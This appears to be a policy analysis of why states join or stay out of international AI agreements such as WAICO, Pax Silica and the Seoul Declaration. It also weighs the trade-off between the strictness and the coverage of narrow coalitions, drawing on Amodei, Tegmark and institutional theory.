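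Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service also argues that Beijing wants to turn access to Chinese AI into long-term influence, with members gradually adopting China's approach to regulation without direct political pressure. Ukraine is not a neutral observer, since it is at war with Russia, a founding member, but the mechanism is plausible. A health ministry that builds its services on Chinese models and has its staff trained in China would find it expensive to switch. A country that builds its data centres with American chips could face much the same problem.

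China presents WAICO as more open than Pax Silica. It has invited the EU and the United States to take part, and it objects to exclusive groupings. In his July speech Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", evidently referring to American export controls. Beijing risked little with the invitations, because the Trump administration rejects global AI governance and was never likely to accept, and they allow China to present any division as Washington's choice.

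In August 2026, US officials drafted a letter asking partner countries to choose between the two sides. Sending it would have given that argument more force, but it is unclear whether they did. The draft shows that someone in the government considered such a demand, but it is weak evidence of settled policy because officials often soften or abandon drafts.

Kazakhstan had the most to lose from an ultimatum to choose between the two groups. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 26 June and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister and the minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

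Kazakhstan's commitments to WAICO and Pax Silica do not obviously conflict in law, because Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and WAICO's published aims do not bar members from joining other groups. Both also suit Kazakhstan, which borders China and Russia, sells minerals that American and European manufacturers want, and has long tried to keep good relations with all of them. WAICO can offer it training and technology, and Pax Silica can offer investment and a market that does not depend on its two large neighbours.

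Kazakhstan's participation in both groups could cause a conflict if Pax Silica's members agreed to keep certain chips or software away from China. Kazakhstan would then have to show that it could protect that technology while sharing technology through an organisation based in Shanghai. American officials might limit what it receives without formally expelling it. As of November 2026, Kazakhstan was still on both lists.

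## Why states sign or stay out

The United States is in 11 of the 13 main civilian agreements on AI, and China is in five. India is in seven, and Brazil is probably in seven too, though not all the same ones.

| Agreement | Entry rule | States | US | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | OECD members, plus others that adhere | 48, plus the EU | Yes | No | No | Yes |
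| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Commitment to the OECD principles | 46, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 only | 7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Host's invitation | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Hosts' invitation | 10, plus the EU | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Hosts' invitation | 27, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes | No |
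| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | No written rule | 9, plus the EU | Yes | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Negotiators sign; others need every party's consent | 20, plus the EU | Signed | No | No | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Open to summit guests | 58 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Every UN member | 193 | Yes, but opposes the panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
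| Pax Silica, 2025 | US invitation, in practice | 26, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Open to summit guests | 86 at publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| WAICO, 2026 | Any state | 38 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The totals depend on which agreements are counted. Adding the 2025 BRICS statement on AI, for example, would raise the totals for Brazil, China and India but not the United States. The overlaps are more informative. Brazil is probably in every agreement that includes China, and India is in all of those except WAICO. Bletchley, the UN bodies and New Delhi probably include all four countries, and none of them requires a government to change anything at home.

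### Two theories of membership

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *Rational Design*, ask why the World Trade Organization seeks a very wide membership while the OECD deliberately restricts its own. Their answer, which dates from 2001, is that governments design institutions to suit the problem they want to solve. They make three predictions about membership:

- Groups stay small when members have strong reasons to cheat. If a group can keep its benefits from outsiders, governments also have a reason to accept its rules in order to get in.
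- Groups restrict entry when they don't know what applicants really want. An applicant that accepts costly reforms shows that it is serious, while one that joins for free shows very little.
- Groups grow when the main dispute is over who gains. More members make more trade-offs possible, and each government worries less about one rival doing better.

Pax Silica fits this theory well, because its members can keep investment and protected technology from outsiders. The Council of Europe's convention also fits well, because its parties take on legal duties and can veto applicants they do not trust. WAICO and the New Delhi summit dealt largely with access to training, data and computing power, and both were open to almost everyone. The Seoul Declaration fits badly, because it contains nothing to enforce and signatories give up nothing by signing. Under this theory, the ten leaders had little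 reason to keep it to themselves.

The theory also assumes that members choose the rules together. But a summit host draws up the guest list largely alone, and may base it on general diplomatic concerns rather than AI.

In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) describe what governments do when they are unhappy with an existing institution. If they cannot change it from inside and have an alternative outside it, they may move the issue to a friendlier body ("regime shifting") or build a new one ("competitive regime creation"). In the 1980s, for example, rich countries wanted stronger patent rules, but developing countries resisted them in the UN's intellectual property agency, where each state has one vote. The rich countries moved the issue to the world trade talks, where developing countries had to accept the resulting agreement or lose the tariff cuts that came with it.

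China has arguably done both with AI, by steering discussion towards the UN and by building WAICO. Guey and colleagues classify WAICO as competitive regime creation.

That is plausible, but WAICO does not yet clearly meet Morse and Keohane's definition, which requires the new institution's rules to conflict with the old one's or significantly modify them. Nothing in WAICO's published aims contradicts the OECD principles, and Brazil accepts both. There is also little sign that China first tried to reform the Global Partnership or the summit series and failed. WAICO would fit the definition better if it adopted technical standards incompatible with Western ones.

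The theory also helps explain US behavior. Morse and Keohane argue that powerful states often prefer to act through a group even when they could act alone, because a group brings support and legitimacy. The Trump administration rejects global AI governance, yet it has recruited 25 other states and the EU into Pax Silica.

### Invitations

If hosts' preferences alone determined membership, most of the missing states would be ones that had not been invited. This was the case at the Seoul leaders' session, and Russia was not invited to the 2024 military AI summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also says the organisers pitched part of the Bletchley summit to "like-minded countries", meaning democracies.

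States invited to a summit do not always endorse its joint text. China has taken part in seven summits whose joint texts were open to it, and endorsed the texts from four: Bletchley, The Hague, Paris and New Delhi.

WAICO is harder to explain this way, because China says that any state may join. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry was still welcoming new members in November 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the fullest list of members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list has 37 of the 38 names, including 11 that earlier accounts had left out, such as Algeria, Cambodia, Oman and Senegal. None of the 37 is an OECD member, and only Indonesia and Kenya also joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

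Open membership has therefore produced a group almost as one-sided as the guest list for the leaders' session in Seoul. Hosts do exclude some states, but one-sided groups also form without exclusion.

### The wording on democratic values

Governments that reject liberal democracy often accept texts that praise it, as China and Russia did at the G20 in 2019 and Egypt did with the OECD principles.

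The wording also does not explain why China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul six months later, since both texts mention human rights. Democracies do not insist on such language either, as Brazil and South Africa showed by joining WAICO.

Some governments outside the West also want these texts to include human rights. Okolo and Raji note that the Santiago Declaration, which Latin American and Caribbean governments produced in 2023, adopts all ten of UNESCO's AI principles and their emphasis on human rights. The African Union's 2024 strategy lists harm to human rights and democracy among the risks of AI.

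Values have more effect on membership when someone can act on them by vetoing an applicant or not inviting a government. Stated values alone probably keep out very few governments, because governments give up so little by signing.

### China's priorities

Chinese officials mostly cite developing countries to explain their AI diplomacy. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that WAICO was also meant to unite the international community, Xinhua reported. The six principles of China's 2025 action plan, as Guey and colleagues translate them, are respect for sovereignty, a development orientation, safety, fairness, open cooperation and benefit to the people. Xu (2025), a Beijing-based commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, presented the planned organisation as a response to "deepening fractures" in global technology.

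*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Beijing now wants to shape international AI rules so that they entrench state control. In Basu's account, American diplomats promoted an open, lightly regulated internet in the 1990s, and China had to live with those norms abroad while it built its own censorship system at home. China later gained influence by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition, rather than by proposing rules. Basu compares Beijing's aim with that of the United States, whose internet rules reflected its democratic values and also benefited Western companies.

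Basu thinks WAICO would let China agree on positions with developing countries before presenting those positions at the UN. Basu also thinks this has become easier because the US State Department has cut the staff and grants it relied on to counter Chinese proposals.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) add a commercial motive in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. If other countries adopt China's approach to regulation, Chinese companies can export their models more easily, while American companies face higher costs.

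These motives are compatible. A training course in Shanghai can help a health ministry, make Chinese standards familiar and win customers for Chinese models, so the course is poor evidence of which motive matters most.

An agreement's subject does not fully explain whether China joins it. Since 2025, China's civilian record has been consistent with a preference for agreements that stress sovereignty and development over those that stress rights and safety. It joined the Paris and New Delhi texts and founded WAICO. But it also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Guey and colleagues score at −1.0, further towards rights and safety than the Seoul Declaration at −0.5.

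A narrower idea of sovereignty explains China's position better. Of the two texts, only the Seoul ministers' statement planned joint thresholds, which could have given other governments a say in how China regulates. The Trump administration is similarly protective of American companies, which is perhaps one reason the US and China could agree on a channel for warnings but not, so far, on common rules.

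Basu writes that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. If so, Beijing is overconfident, because large majorities in the General Assembly have passed resolutions on autonomous weapons while China abstained. Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but two months later 28 other governments signed the WAICO agreement with China.

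But Basu still looks right on the broader point that many developing countries buy Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without adopting China's view of the state. China and Zambia's group on AI capacity-building at the UN has eighty members, counting UN bodies, or about twice as many as WAICO, so capacity-building evidently appeals to more governments than a treaty does.

### Staff, institutes and computing power

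Many governments lack the people and equipment to participate fully in AI diplomacy. Okolo and Raji report that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, against 67% worldwide, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or draft policy. A ministry with no AI team will struggle to send experts to two years of treaty talks or set up a safety institute.

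Weak capacity does not stop poor countries from signing declarations. Most African states were in none of the initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted up to May 2024, but eleven months later 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rwanda. Their ministries probably did not grow much in that time, but this time an African government was the host and the text was about African needs.

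Preparation may still affect who gets into Western-led meetings. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African signatories in Seoul, are all among the 13 countries with a strategy or draft. Only six of WAICO's 13 African members are on that list. Sudan, which has been at war since 2023, is one of the seven that are not. The numbers are small, and the list dates from a year after Seoul, so the difference is only suggestive.

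A lack of capacity can even be a reason to join. WAICO's first priority is to build capacity, and SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technology of their own. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*, an Indian commentary, says China's offer of training and access fits developing countries' complaints well.

Capacity better explains which states draft texts and test models than which states sign. It doesn't explain the absences of China, India or the United States at all.

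### Alliances and chips

Consistent with this explanation, American allies stay out of WAICO, apart from Brazil, which is only formally an ally. But allies do not reliably follow the United States when it refuses a text. All 27 EU members signed in Paris without it, as did Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. At least 28 treaty allies endorsed the 2026 military text that the United States declined. Britain is more of an exception, since it made the same choice as the United States in both Paris and New Delhi.

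Control over chip exports may give Washington more influence over partners that are not treaty allies. The United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019 and restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia told investors that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market. A government that wants Nvidia's best chips has good reason to avoid appearing to help China get around those rules.

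The United Arab Emirates fits this pattern. It signed alongside China in Paris, but in 2026 it joined Pax Silica and not WAICO. In July the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after receiving support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. That suggests Washington uses chip access as a reward, although here the reward was for help in a war rather than for a choice about AI agreements.

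Kazakhstan joined both groups, which shows that the pressure has limits. It may weaken further as Chinese hardware improves. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a system that links many chips to train large models. InfoCom reports that Nvidia believes its exclusion from China has helped competitors attract more customers and developers. Chinese companies' products are also often cheaper than Western ones, according to Basu.

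Chip controls cannot explain why China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, because the main restrictions were in place before both summits.

India is a good test of all five explanations because it signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement but stayed out of WAICO. Any state may join WAICO, so India was not excluded. The lack of a values test probably did not deter it, since Brazil and South Africa joined. India also cannot object to the development agenda as such, because it backed the BRICS statement, which has the same orientation score as WAICO. It has far more staff and computing power than most WAICO members.

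The remaining explanation for India's absence from WAICO is geopolitical alignment, though this is inferred from India's position and its government has not given it as a reason. India joined Pax Silica five months before the Shanghai signing. It has a long-running border dispute with China, and Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO. India also hosted its own summit in February 2026 and wants to speak for developing countries itself. It can work with China in BRICS, where it is a founding member, but China proposed and hosts WAICO.

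### Changes of government

None of the five explanations accounts for the American refusal in Paris. The United States had an invitation and ample staff, most of its allies signed, and the text contained no values requirement that the country would fail. The United States had changed presidents since Seoul, which probably also explains why it declined the 2026 military text.

The new administration has also left some groups of friendly governments. Basu reports that at the start of 2026 it withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of mostly democratic governments that promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. At the New Delhi summit, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the aim was to make sure "the world uses the American AI stack", from chips upwards. A voluntary declaration about spreading AI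 is compatible with that aim.

Koremenos and colleagues assume that states know what they want and design institutions accordingly. This assumption is less useful when an election can reverse what a founding member wants. A change of leadership doesn't explain why China didn't sign in Seoul, though, because China had the same leadership at both summits.

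## What narrow membership does to global AI norms

A small coalition can agree on stricter rules than a large one, but its rules cover less of the world's AI development. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on how much development happens outside the coalition and what kind of harm its members want to prevent.

### Starting small and growing

Many international organisations started with far fewer members than their founders eventually wanted. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that starting small can be a rational strategy. The governments that most want to cooperate agree on demanding rules first, and later applicants have to accept those rules. If everyone had joined at the start, the reluctant governments would have bargained the rules down. The European Union works roughly like this, since candidates must adopt existing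 EU law rather than renegotiate it.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose five states each have a fifth of the world's frontier AI development. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the strictest rules they will accept are 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2. A group can adopt only a rule that every member accepts, so its most reluctant member sets the limit. A crude score for the rule is its strictness multiplied by the share of development it covers.

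| Members, by the most they will accept | Strictest common rule | Share covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 9, 8 | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 9, 8, 7 | 7 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 9, 8, 7, 3 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| All five | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |

The club of three does best. A club of two would do worse, and adding a fourth state reduces strictness far more than it increases coverage.

Real states don't have equal shares of frontier development. If outsiders hold a share *s*, the club of three scores 7 × (1 − *s*) and the group of five still scores 2. The club does better as long as *s* is below 5/7, or about 71%.

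These scores assume that outsiders have no rules. If the two states outside the club regulated themselves at 3 and 2, the world's total score with equal shares would be 5.2. Non-members' domestic rules can therefore matter a good deal, even if those states never sign anything.

The club could do better still by adding members without weakening its rule. The state that will accept only 3 would need benefits worth four points to accept 7, and the last state would need benefits worth five. Access to chips or to a large market might be enough.

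This argument's weak point is its assumption that small clubs use their freedom to be strict. The ten states behind the Seoul Declaration adopted no binding rule, and the network of safety institutes has set no thresholds in two years. A club that could agree on strict rules but settles for weak ones gives up coverage without gaining strictness. The EU, which has binding AI legislation, is a better example of what a limited group can do.

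### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a political case for a narrow coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself, and worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

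Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a growing number of countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hopes even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

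Like Downs and colleagues, Amodei wants to start with a small coalition and expand it. But Downs and colleagues focus on strict rules for members, while Amodei's coalition begins by restricting outsiders. Governments could carry out much of his 2024 plan without adopting any safety rules. Pax Silica comes fairly close to this, although it includes several non-democratic governments.

Amodei tied the coalition more closely to safety in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered. He argues that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and nobody could make them stop. Denying them chips would instead give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully under common legal rules. He does not expect the buffer to last longer, because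 China will learn to make its own advanced chips.

He also wants the democracies themselves never to use AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda, and then to try to make that restraint an international taboo. Under this proposal, a norm that starts in a narrow group would end up applying to everyone.

The plan depends on democracies using the buffer for safety. Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected both the export controls and the regulation that his company, Anthropic, supports. The United States does restrict China's access to advanced chips, but it has shown little interest in joint rules for its own companies. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would lose heavily if governments halted the technology. This commercial interest is a reason to examine Amodei's claim that no agreement with China could work, though he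 may still be right.

A critic in Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" for setting good democracies against bad autocracies, and objects to strengthening the US military under its present leadership. Amodei has partly answered this. He lists democracies second, just after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might abuse powerful AI, though he still wants to arm democracies within limits.

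### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to the first essay within weeks. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that an entente would make everyone less safe, including its members. If the West tries to win, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Companies are also closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, than to knowing how to control it. Tegmark therefore calls the competition a "suicide race", which the first country to build AGI would lose along with everyone else.

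Tegmark would rather have each country set its own safety standards, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standard. AGI would first need a numerical safety guarantee, like the one regulators require for jet engines, which have a less than 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. National regulators would later compare and harmonise their rules, and the United States and China could jointly pressure all other countries to follow. In a later comment, Tegmark added that the United States and China would each hold back to stop their own companies from building something that could take power from their governments, not because of a treaty.

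Amodei and Tegmark agree that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they disagree about whether developers can learn to control it in time and about what China would do. If Tegmark is right about control, a two-year lead would not help a coalition, which would only lose control of AI first. But a strict American standard would give the lead to an authoritarian government if Amodei is right about China.

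Both points remain unsettled. Chinese leaders have repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, which fits Tegmark's view of their interests. But neither country has adopted a national standard requiring companies to prove that an AGI system is safe before building it.

Tegmark's plan has two governments agreeing on standards and "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world", which would leave most countries with even less say than they had in Seoul.

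### When outsiders keep building

Strict rules could also push development out of a coalition. In the five-state example with equal shares, the club of three starts with a score of 4.2. It falls below the broad agreement's score of 2 once about 52% of its development has moved to the two outsiders. If outsiders already held 60% of the world's development, the club would start at 2.8 and fall below 2 after losing only about 29% of its own.

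More developers would probably leave as the rules got stricter. If each point of strictness drove away 5% of the club's development, a rule of 7 would still score 2.7. If each point drove away 10%, it would score 1.3, and even the club's best choice, a rule of 5, would score only 1.5, less than the broad agreement.

Frontier developers can't easily move to countries outside a coalition, because they need data centres, specialists and customers. A coalition with a large market can also apply its rules to any company that sells there, wherever the company trained its model. EU rules often spread this way, which researchers call the Brussels effect.

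Outsiders may grow faster, though. If their share started at 40% and rose five percentage points a year, it would pass 71% in the seventh year. Amodei's chip controls are meant to slow that growth.

The type of harm matters even more. Multiplying strictness by coverage makes sense for harms that mostly stay where people use a system, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits, but much less sense for a system that could help someone start a pandemic. In the extreme case, everyone's safety depends only on the least regulated developer, so the club of three scores 0 and the agreement of five scores 2, whatever share the outsiders hold.

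The club's rules still remove some of the ways a disaster could start, so that view understates the club's value. If we suppose instead that each unregulated state has an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster over some period, the total risk depends on how quickly regulation reduces that 10%.

| Effect of regulation on each state's risk | Three states at 7, two unregulated | All five at 2 |
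|---|---|---|
| Each point of strictness removes one percentage point | 26% | 34% |
| A rule of 2 cuts the risk to 2%, a rule of 7 to 1% | 21% | 10% |

If basic precautions, such as testing whether models can help with weapons and protecting them from theft, would remove most of the danger, the broad agreement is better because everyone would take them, even though three countries could do much more on their own. If only very strict rules help, the narrow club is safer, although a 26% chance of disaster is still terrible.

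#### Who is outside

Estimates of the outsiders' share vary widely with the measure. Okolo and Raji report that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. By that measure, China alone would bring the outsiders to a US-led club almost to the 71% line. But the United States has nearly half of the world's data centres, so the share of data centres outside the ten states of the Seoul Declaration is well below that line. Neither measures frontier development directly, but data centres are the better guide because frontier models need huge amounts of computing power, while patents cover every kind of AI.

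The estimates matter less when the United States is not in a coalition, because the outsiders then usually include both leading AI powers and the outsiders' share is probably above 71% by any sensible measure. This applies to the 45 states behind the 2026 declaration on military AI, and to the Council of Europe's convention as long as only the EU has ratified it. Having many middle powers as members does not make up for the absence of American companies.

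China is the outsider that matters most to the US-led groups. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI and considers it the country most likely to take the lead, but he thinks it is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish many of their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download these weights, run the model privately and try to train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

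Open weights therefore let models developed outside a coalition affect people inside it, even if no company relocates. A rule on the sale of AI services has limited effect on a model someone already has on their own computer. Admitting China would not automatically solve this, since Meta and the French company Mistral have also published model weights, and their governments signed both Seoul texts. The members would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish.

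### The legitimacy objection

Critics from the Global South object to a small group writing rules for everyone, even if the rules are good. Okolo and Raji point out that the OECD principles, the Global Partnership's principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without most of the countries they call the Global Majority. Through the Brussels effect, these countries may end up conforming to rules that don't suit their economies, their social norms or their capacity to enforce them.

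The African Union's AI strategy shows which risks a different group of governments would include. It divides them into environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies; system-level risks, such as bias; structural risks, such as unemployment; and risks to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. The severe risks that ministers identified in Seoul were weapons and the loss of human oversight. Even if those are more dangerous, a government with a water shortage would understandably want a different list.

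Guey and colleagues find a similar pattern across international agreements. On their index of orientation, negative scores indicate a lean towards rights and safety, and positive scores a lean towards sovereignty and development. The four bodies that they think admit members by shared values average −1.25, while the four open to every state average +1.1. But BRICS also restricts membership, and its AI statement scores +2.0. The emphasis therefore depends on who the members are, and restricting membership does not by itself produce strong rules on rights or safety.

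Exclusion can also make rules less effective, because governments have less reason to spend scarce money on enforcing rules they had no part in writing. This seems plausible but is hard to test with AI agreements, since few of them require enforcement.

Supporters of narrow coalitions can reply that governments do not necessarily represent their people. Amodei makes this point about China, whose citizens have no voice in what their government does. A body with 193 member governments could therefore represent far fewer of the world's people than its size suggests.

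The strategy of starting small that Downs and colleagues describe works only if latecomers cannot renegotiate the rules, which makes the legitimacy objection hard to answer. A coalition could give new members a real chance to revise its rules, but it would then risk losing the strictness that justified starting small.

### Norms that spread without signatures

Governments and companies can adopt a norm without joining the coalition that wrote it. The clearest case from Seoul is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted on the first day of the summit. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, names all of them:

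- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- other states behind the Seoul Declaration: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), and Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea)
- elsewhere: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China)

Thirteen of the 16 companies therefore came from the ten states that signed the leaders' Declaration. But Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, accepted the same terms as OpenAI and Google, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministerial statement issued the next day. Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks, and the UK government expected the leading developers to do so before the Paris summit in February 2025. Three days before that summit began, the UK government added more organisations to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,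 AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

That list shows which companies made a promise, not whether they kept it. Zhipu AI may also have had commercial reasons to sign, such as reassuring foreign customers. Later, in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Some of these commitments, such as red-teaming, overlapped with the earlier ones.

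China released its safety framework four months after the Seoul summit and revised it in September 2025. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, lists the revised version. It describes China's documents as balancing development with safety and offering guidelines for trustworthy AI to address the loss of control, a danger much like the one the Seoul ministers had named.

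Western and Chinese governments differ more in what they make compulsory. The US standards agency NIST offers a voluntary framework for finding and managing risks throughout an AI system's life. California and the EU have gone further on severe risks but let developers set their own thresholds. China's binding rules deal largely with content, including how companies must label AI-generated material, while its guidance on catastrophic risks is softer.

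The Seoul texts are unlikely to be the main cause of China's interest in severe risks, since Premier Li Qiang had called human control a red line before the summit and China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration. Chinese officials probably read much of the same research as Western officials and reached some of the same conclusions.

Such ideas spread partly through experts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the team behind the World Internet Conference report. Its contributors included people from the Chinese AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as academics from Britain and Germany. They cite NIST's framework and the network of safety institutes as contributions to global governance. They also use figures from the OECD, to which China does not belong, to show that recorded AI incidents rose from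 about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Better reporting may explain some of that increase. The contributors are far from accepting the whole Western approach, since they criticise export controls and want the UN at the centre.

General principles spread more easily than detailed procedures. One Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji examined would require AI systems to respect human rights, privacy, transparency and fairness, all familiar from Western texts. But it has no equivalent of the EU's risk categories and omits the OECD's principles on sustainability and inclusive growth. Although Kenya and Nigeria both signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Kenya's bill takes quite a different approach and would create a licensing system for AI and robotics.

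Narrow membership does the most damage to norms that work only if the important countries take part, such as shared thresholds and access to another country's confidential test results. A government outside a coalition cannot achieve either of these on its own, though it can still copy a list of risks or a testing method.

### One forum or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), published six years before WAICO's founding, compared a single global AI body with multiple institutions with different members and rules. It drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements and found serious drawbacks to both approaches.

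A central body can be powerful enough to influence other treaties. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization's rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987, governments used the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, to encourage a group of replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and they took decades to correct this.

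Attending many forums is also expensive, especially for poor countries. To attend the main AI talks in 2026, a foreign ministry would have needed people in A Coruña and New Delhi in February, in Geneva and Shanghai in July, in Geneva again in September and November, and at WAICO's first summit in November.

On the other hand, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a tariff cut of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%, though they also had harder subjects to settle. A central institution can also fail all at once, or give lobbyists a single target. And negotiators seeking broad participation may weaken the rules to bring in a country that later leaves. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement avoided most legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but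 the United States later left.

The AI record since then only loosely fits these expectations, because small or selective groups have not always moved faster. WAICO, which is open to every state, went from proposal to signing in about a year, although few members have ratified its agreement. The Council of Europe's convention has a much stricter entry procedure and is still not in force two years after governments began signing it.

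Cihon and colleagues are also ambivalent about forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever body suits it best. Powerful states are usually better at it, but campaigners and smaller states can use it too, as they did when they left a blocked UN forum and wrote a treaty banning landmines. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the talks in Geneva remain deadlocked. They would probably get a strong treaty without Russia or the United States, and would face the same choice between strictness and coverage as the five imaginary states.

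Cihon and colleagues suggest judging a patchwork of governance bodies by whether its parts contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether new bodies form to fill gaps.

So far there are few direct contradictions between the coalitions' AI norms, partly because most of the texts are too general to conflict. The sharpest dispute is over access to technology, where American chip controls clash with China's demand for openness. Coordination is uneven. The OECD and the Global Partnership have combined their work, and Kenya and Kazakhstan belong to groups on both sides, but the safety institute network has no formal link with its Chinese counterpart.

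WAICO, the New Delhi summit and the Current AI foundation have filled some gaps by addressing training, public data or access to computing power, which the earlier Western-led agreements mostly neglected. But none of them has produced common thresholds for dangerous AI. Governments seem much more willing to create new forums where they can offer something and take credit for it than ones where they must accept limits on their own companies.

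That matters because Cihon and colleagues had listed highly capable AI among the problems that international law did not clearly cover. In their companion paper, *Fragmentation and the Future*, they applied the same trade-offs to highly capable AI. They expected fragmentation to last for a while and wanted someone to monitor whether the patchwork was organising itself or was inadequate.

Others have since become more comfortable with fragmentation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when hopes for a coherent global system gave way to regulatory fragmentation, and recommends embracing it. The Carnegie Endowment was more cautious in 2024, arguing that some fragmentation was inevitable and that policymakers should try to reconcile the different arrangements. Events in 2026 support the more cautious view. Countries can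 reasonably have different rules on privacy or copyright, but separate forums have not produced the common limits that severe risks call for.

It is unclear who could do the monitoring that Cihon and colleagues recommended. They suggested the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordination board. China has little reason to accept the OECD as a judge of its organisation. Beijing would find the UN's new scientific panel more acceptable, but the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.
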